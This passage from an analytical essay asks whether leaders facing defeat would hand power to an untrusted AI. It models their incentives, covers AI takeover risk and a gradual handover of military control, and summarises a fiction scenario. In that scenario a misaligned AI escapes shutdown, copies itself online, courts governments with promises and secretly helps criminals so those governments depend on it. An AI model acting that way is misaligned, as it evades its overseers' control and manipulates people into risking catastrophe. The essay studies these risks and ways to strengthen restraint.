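Isolation could make this worse. In a set of experiments with more than 10,000 people, also in Jeon and Mago's review, the share of destructive choices rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could tell who was responsible. It fell again when others could see the choices or when the group had to discuss its reasons. A leader in a bunker may be surrounded by people who carry out his orders without asking him to justify them and who feel that the responsibility is his. Human contact may also help. In one small experiment,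 22% of participants destroyed a partner's money, but none did when participants had hugged before the game.

Losing every heir and every cause would by itself leave a leader indifferent rather than spiteful, but it could also remove the concerns that had kept him from acting on an existing hatred. Suppose a leader gives his children a weight of 0.2 and the enemy a weight of minus 0.1, and a catastrophe would make each 10 points worse off. He counts the catastrophe as a loss of 2 and a gain of 1, so he refuses to cause it. If the children die, only the gain is left, although he hates the enemy no more than before. An enemy who kills a leader's family may therefore remove his strongest reason for restraint. Saddam's sons died five months before his capture, but he still had living daughters and had no weapon that could have caused a catastrophe.

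No study has tested whether these conditions affect doomed leaders. They may also be too common in defeat to predict much, since almost every defeated ruler is humiliated and most look for someone to blame.

### A short and unreliable record

It is hard to find even one certain case of a leader who had no hope left and destroyed things purely out of spite. Hitler is the best candidate, but he may still have been hoping for a miracle.

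The small number of cases is not very reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty doomed leaders would destroy everything they could out of spite, and that only ten have had the means and the time to do it. There would still be a 60% chance that none of the ten had done it.

The record may also leave out leaders whom other people stopped. Officers can delay a destructive order until it no longer matters, and a ruler who has lost control of his army may never give the order. Some leaders die, flee or fall to a coup before they have a chance to act out of spite. Afterwards, those who obeyed such an order have a reason to keep quiet about it.

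Other errors make spite look more common than it is. The victors usually write the history of a defeated ruler and have little reason to look for a generous motive. Subordinates on trial benefit from describing their leader as a madman they resisted, as Speer did. And a leader who could have destroyed something but chose not to may leave no evidence of the decision.

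## Would any of these concerns stop a leader from empowering an untrusted AI?

Desperate leaders have sometimes held back weapons, as Umezu did with plague fleas, but few of those weapons could have saved them, so refusing to use them required little concern for others. An untrusted AI might win the war. Concern for a family, a nation or humanity could still make a leader refuse it, but only if that concern were much stronger.

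The simple model gives a rough measure of how much stronger these concerns would have to be. Its threshold weight is *s* / (*qD* − *sG*), where *s* and *q* are the chances of rescue and catastrophe, and *G* and *D* are how much better rescue and how much worse catastrophe would be than defeat for whatever the leader cares about. An AI can change all four numbers compared with earlier weapons, and most of the changes make restraint harder.

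### A weapon that might work

An AI that could break into enemy networks, direct drones and run arms factories might turn a war around. That raises *s*, and the threshold weight rises at least as fast. So love for children living abroad might stop a leader from spreading plague but not from accepting the AI.

A leader facing ruin may not have time to build a powerful AI. In March 1945 Speer estimated that Germany had four to eight weeks left, and nobody could build such a system that quickly while bombs were falling on the power stations. A government so close to defeat would have to use an AI it already had, or one it had stolen or borrowed. The temptation to empower an untrusted AI is therefore probably greatest earlier, when a leader can see defeat coming but the data centres are still running.

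*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes an argument that should make that leader hesitate. The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this could happen only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would keep up. But in theory, people are also most likely to lose control of an AI when its abilities grow that fast. The paper takes no position on how likely that is.

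If they are right, *s* and *q* rise together. Multiplying both by ten leaves the threshold weight unchanged, so a leader would need no more concern to refuse an AI strong enough to beat a superpower than to refuse a weak one. This helps only if the leader recognises that a more powerful AI is also more dangerous.

### What leaders say about the danger

In 1962 nobody doubted that nuclear weapons would destroy cities. But no AI has yet caused a catastrophe, so a leader has to rely on other people's estimates of *q*, which differ enormously.

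*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* collects what the heads of AI companies have said about the chance of an AI takeover or similar disaster. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put it at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

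Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that Amodei led a call in September 2026 to slow AI development, joined by Altman and Musk. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the same danger. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him saying it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

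Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagrees. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports that he called predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so a slowdown would hurt it. The executives who give warnings have interests too, since talk of a dangerously powerful product may impress investors, and they give up little by calling for a slowdown until someone actually slows down. But telling customers and regulators that a product might kill them is a poor way to sell it, so the warnings are probably sincere.

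All of these executives still run companies that build advanced AI. Most would probably defend this by saying that their rivals would build it anyway. Someone who put the chance of doom at 10% and would build it even if every rival held off must think doom is less than nine times as bad as winning is good.

President Trump has publicly described the danger as much lower. Financial Express reports that in September he told Huang, by phone at a conference, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also said the country needed only a smart president.

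He was a little more open in an interview with Ross Douthat broadcast on 8 November. Douthat pointed out that industry leaders speak of a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump answered that the risk was less real than people claimed, that the Justice Department could manage it, and that China would have the technology in any case. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* adds that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. At a summit in Shenzhen later that month, he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

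President Xi Jinping of China has sounded more cautious. In *'Always under human control'* (2026), Stan reports China's account of Xi's talks with Trump in Washington that September, in which Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI. At Shenzhen, he again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither president seems to have given a figure for the risk. Xi may think it is high, but Trump says the United States is ahead in the race. If that is true, China has a reason to favour restraint whatever Xi believes.

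In September the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue's aims include sharing ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the Shenzhen meeting he said the presidents had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*), but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

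Governments rarely set up emergency channels for dangers they consider imaginary, so both presumably think a serious accident is possible. But these steps require little sacrifice, and none of them, as reported, limits what companies in either country may build. They are much more consistent with a belief that the risk is real but manageable than with a belief that the risk is 10%.

None of these people faces ruin. A leader facing ruin who wanted to believe the risk was small could easily find a respected businessman or a president who agreed. The lower the leader's estimate of *q*, the stronger their concerns would have to be for them to refuse to empower the AI. A leader who shared Trump's belief that "if we don't have it, China's going to have it" would also think that refusing reduced the risk by less.

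### Handing over power a little at a time

Castro knew that he was asking for a nuclear war, but a leader who empowers an AI may never give an order that looks like destroying the world. The AI might first suggest targets, then choose them, then fire without waiting for approval, and each change would look like a sensible response to a faster enemy.

Dividing the gamble into steps makes no difference to a leader who reasons consistently. If each of ten steps adds two percentage points to the chance of rescue and one point to the chance of catastrophe, and *D* is 10, the threshold weight for every step is 0.2, the same as for the whole gamble. But people tend to round small risks down to nothing. A leader who does so at each step sees ten improvements with no risk, so no amount of concern for others would stop them, even though the total risk reaches about 10%.

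Earlier steps also weaken the case against later ones. Once an AI runs the computer networks and arms factories, withholding the missiles may not make anyone much safer, so handing them over would add little to *q*. Going slowly lets officers watch how the AI behaves, but good behaviour in the early steps proves little about how it will behave later.

An AI might gain power without any leader deciding to give it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. This is his judgment, and he says that concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or worsen a war are still lacking.

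### What the AI could promise

Unlike a plague flea, an AI can bargain. It could offer to bring a leader's children to safety, rebuild the country or spread the cause. If the leader believes the offer, *G* rises, because victory with the AI's help brings more. If the AI also promises to spare the family after taking control, *D* falls.

The AI could make the leader the same kind of offer. Suppose the leader believes that life under the AI would be half as good as rescue and would leave the family only 2 points worse off than defeat would, rather than 10. With a 20% chance of rescue, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a *G* of 0, the threshold weight rises from 0.2 to 1.25.

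Victory may also be a larger prize than staying in office. Katzke and Futerman argue that even a firmly controlled superintelligence would give its controllers so much power at home that it would probably end liberal democracy. They count this as a danger to the United States, but an embattled ruler might find it attractive. A larger personal prize raises the threshold weight in proportion.

The leader could not check any of these promises, but someone who expects the enemy to hang them may prefer a doubtful promise to death. The hardest leader to win over would be one who cares about humanity as a whole, because a catastrophe harms humanity by definition. The AI could not promise to spare what that leader cares about, so it would have to deny that it meant any harm.

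The table adds some of these differences one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The numbers are invented.

| What the leader is considering | *s* | *q*, as the leader sees it | *G* | *D* | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon that can hardly help | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
| An AI that might win the war | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| The leader trusts people who play down the danger | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 |
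| The AI promises to spare the family if it takes control | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 0.8 |
| The AI also promises them a better life after victory | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If mild decency is enough to make a leader refuse the weapon in the first row, that leader would need 400 times as much concern to refuse the AI in the last row.

### Fewer people to say no

In 1918 German sailors stopped their fleet's last attack, and in 1945 German officials obstructed some of Hitler's orders. The formula leaves out the chance that subordinates refuse, because refusal doesn't affect whether the leader wants to give the order. If subordinates block half of all such orders, *s* and *q* both halve, so the threshold weight stays the same but the danger to everyone else falls by half.

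An AI that operates weapons and factories would replace many of the people who might refuse a leader's orders. Most of those people, like the German officials, would expect to outlive a defeat, so they would have more to lose from a last gamble than the leader would.

A leader would still need engineers to install the system and keep it powered, and officers to give it access to weapons. Their best opportunity to refuse comes before the AI takes over, since few of them may be in a position to do so afterwards. The AI would greatly reduce a leader's dependence on other people compared with Hitler's demolitions, which needed thousands of willing participants, but the reduction is smaller compared with nuclear weapons, which a small number of officers can already launch. The understanding that Bessent described would keep a person in the chain, though an officer who approves whatever the machine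 recommends is a weak safeguard.

### Should the weaker side pause?

A leader who is losing an AI race and cares whether humanity survives has an argument for stopping first and doing so openly. If the laggard is going to lose anyway, continuing to race only pushes the frontrunner to cut corners. Stopping gives the frontrunner room to slow down and make its AI safer, which makes the laggard less likely to die.

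The argument requires the laggard to be nearly certain that it cannot win and to prefer its rival's victory to catastrophe. The danger must be substantial, and a slower frontrunner must be able to reduce it. Coming second must also be worth little, because a laggard that could make good use of a second-best AI would lose something by stopping. The frontrunner must see that the laggard has really stopped, and must be confident that it could slow down without losing its lead and speed up in time if the laggard started again.

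Suppose that if both keep racing, the laggard has a 2% chance of winning and there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that a pause by both would cut that risk to 10%. Suppose also that the laggard values its own victory at 1, catastrophe at 0 and the rival's victory at 1 minus the laggard's enmity. The laggard does better by pausing if its enmity is below about 0.83. If its chance of winning were 10%, that threshold would fall to 0.5. If the frontrunner did not slow down, pausing would never be better, because the laggard would give up its small chance of winning without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

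A doomed leader with no residual concern has an enmity of 1 and would not pause in any of these cases. The leader from the simple model whose weight of 0.2 gave an enmity of 1/3 would pause whenever the frontrunner responded. Pausing would not save this leader, so only concern for others could motivate it.

The conditions may be rare. If AI progress comes in sudden jumps, a laggard that looks beaten might still overtake the frontrunner. A pause of a few months may be too short to make an AI trustworthy, in which case it hardly reduces the danger. If there are several laggards, they all have to stop. The conditions also hold most clearly when the frontrunner is far ahead and the race is already very dangerous, so racing harder to bring them about would be a mistake.

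The laggard could also attack its rival's AI programme, which would be much worse than racing. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state that cannot keep up with a rival's weapons may try to wreck them. If superintelligence would let one country disable another's nuclear deterrent, the threatened country could rationally attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited, though a doomed leader has less reason than most to worry about escalation.

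### Is losing nearly as bad as catastrophe?

People who favour racing often say that second place would be intolerable. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently, and that any treaty would be unstable because a state could easily break out of it. Hunter Ash, writing in 2026, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can own without firing. He says that for people who fear AI, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. If one side cheated and succeeded, a country that had kept its word would have no way to respond. He concludes that deterrence does not work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

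The essay responds that how bad it would be to lose the race does not settle whether an agreement is possible. If the other side is holding off, a country does not lose the race whether it holds off too or builds alone. Its choice therefore depends on the chance of doom, how bad doom is and how good winning is. If doom is likely enough or bad enough, neither side gains by cheating on an honest partner. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each player does best by cooperating if confident that the other will. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion and call the race a trust dilemma.

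The worse losing would be, the more confident each side must be that the other is keeping the agreement. In the essay's set-up, two equal rivals either build or hold off. Suppose that winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the chance of doom is 20%. A country that cheats on an honest partner ends up 1 point worse off on average. If the partner is secretly building and losing is worth −1, joining the race gains 0.8 points, so the country should keep its word unless it thinks the partner is more than 56% likely to be cheating. If losing is worth −9, as bad as doom, joining the race gains 4 points, and a suspicion of just over 20% is enough to break the agreement. Fear of defeat therefore makes agreements fragile, as Aschenbrenner and Ash say, but not impossible.

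The case for treating defeat as almost equal to extinction is stronger here than in earlier wars, because a victor with a superintelligence might never lose power. But a commenter on the essay argues that the winners would be unlikely to wipe out the losers, and that rival countries share many values that would still shape the future. That argument seems better unless the victors intend genocide. Trump described coming second to China as "an unbelievable disadvantage", which sounds much more like a serious setback than the end of the world.

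A doomed leader has a different problem with any agreement not to build the AI. In the essay's model, nothing happens if neither side builds, but a leader who is losing a war faces ruin if nothing changes. Katzke and Futerman likewise assume that states put their own survival first, though a state can survive even if its ruler does not. An AI agreement would therefore not restrain such a leader unless it came with tolerable terms for ending the war.

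### A losing side that turns to AI, in fiction

No losing government seems to have knowingly handed power to an AI it distrusted. Scenarios describe such cases, but they are evidence only of what their writers find plausible, not of how leaders behave.

The most relevant source is AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story set in 2027. Agent-4, a misaligned AI that its American developer is shutting down, escapes and spreads copies of itself online. It then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, conceding that they cannot fully trust it but arguing that they should trust the United States even less. It offers them military parity, says they can switch it off at any time, and tells the more corruptible ones that it could also help them personally.

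The United States threatens to isolate any country that uses Agent-4. It also offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that open their data centres to inspection, and gives its closest allies a say in the most important decisions. The close allies accept. More than a dozen other countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, decide that the offer would leave them dependent on Washington, and cautiously begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and terrorists so that these governments will need it more. By the end of the year, many have put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

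The story shows how a disputed danger, a gradual handover and an AI that makes promises could reinforce one another. But its leaders fear being left behind, not being hanged, so it would not describe doomed leaders even if it came true. The story also makes its AI superhumanly persuasive. The American counter-offer does not guarantee access to later, better models, which may be why it attracts mostly countries that already trust the United States.

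Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project comments that the story's sudden upheaval and grand treaty feel too fast and too optimistic to him. He still takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises, in which people act out an AI crisis. He doesn't report how often a losing player turned to an AI that they distrusted. Even if he did, that would be limited evidence about real leaders, because the players have no children in danger and no country to lose, and may take a wild risk just to see what happens.

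### What could strengthen restraint

Clear evidence of danger raises the leader's estimate of *q*. Such evidence would work best if both sides had produced or checked it together before any war, because a warning from the enemy during a war looks like a trick. In the story, Chinese officials conclude that the Americans called Agent-4 misaligned only because it would not serve American dominance. The testing practices and incident reports that Bessent described could provide shared evidence if the two governments exchange them. A leader's own engineers are probably the most believable witnesses, and the same evidence would give them and the officers around them a reason to refuse. But honest tests might also show that an AI is safer than people feared, and a leader who would have refused might then go ahead.

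Each side also needs to know what the other is building. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, and inspections have worked under those conditions before. That may be true of a giant secret project, but a desperate leader might use a copy of a commercial model, or one stolen by spies, which inspectors would find much harder to spot.

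Assurances about what happens after defeat change both *G* and *D*, because both are measured from defeat. Each point by which defeat becomes more bearable lowers *G* by one and raises *D* by one. Suppose a leader cares about a country that would score 5 after rescue, 1 after defeat and −5 after catastrophe, so *G* is 4 and *D* is 6. With a 20% chance of rescue and a 10% chance of catastrophe, no amount of patriotism would stop the gamble. If the enemy convincingly promises to leave the country free and intact, so that defeat scores 4, *G* falls to 1 and *D* rises to 9. The threshold weight is then about 0.29.

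An enemy can promise to protect some things a leader cares about, such as a family's safety or a nation's self-government. Some causes can also survive defeat in a reduced form, as the Japanese throne did after an American reply that hinted at its survival without guaranteeing it. The Allies could not have made such an offer to a leader who cared about National Socialism, because destroying it was one of their aims.

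Powerful AI makes these promises harder to believe. A victor usually has some reason to keep its word, because it will need the defeated population's cooperation and may want other enemies to surrender later. A victor with a superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation. It would therefore help to promise less and deliver more before the surrender, so that a leader doesn't have to trust the enemy's good intentions. For example, the leader's children could move to a neutral country during the war, and allies or neutral states could join the peace terms and station their own people in the defeated country.

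### Do assurances reward threats?

The obvious objection is that if a leader can win concessions by threatening to release a dangerous AI, others will make the same threat, and some may acquire an untrusted AI just to have something to bargain with. Softer terms could also make starting a war less frightening.

The objection is strongest against concessions that a leader gets only by making the threat, and much weaker against a standing policy that covers every defeated enemy. If the victors announce in advance that they will never harm a leader's family or destroy the country, a leader gains nothing extra by threatening the world, because the protection applies anyway. The victors also owe most of this protection to the children and civilians concerned, whatever the leader has done. Letting the leader escape punishment, by contrast, is a reward, and it may be needed for a leader who cares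 about nobody else.

Assurances may be worth giving even if they encourage some threats. Suppose that 40% of doomed leaders who have an untrusted AI would use it without assurances, and only 10% would with them. The expected number who use it would still fall as long as the assurances led fewer than four times as many doomed leaders to obtain the AI. Nobody knows the real figures. Assurances that end wars earlier would also leave fewer leaders in a desperate position for long.

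The policy could backfire with a spiteful leader. A leader who hates their own people, as Hitler did if Speer reported him accurately, would be more tempted to destroy the country on learning that it would recover and prosper, because raising *D* increases the harm a catastrophe would do. Promises about the nation would not deter such a leader, so stopping the gamble would depend on the engineers and officers, who would have good reason to want those promises kept.
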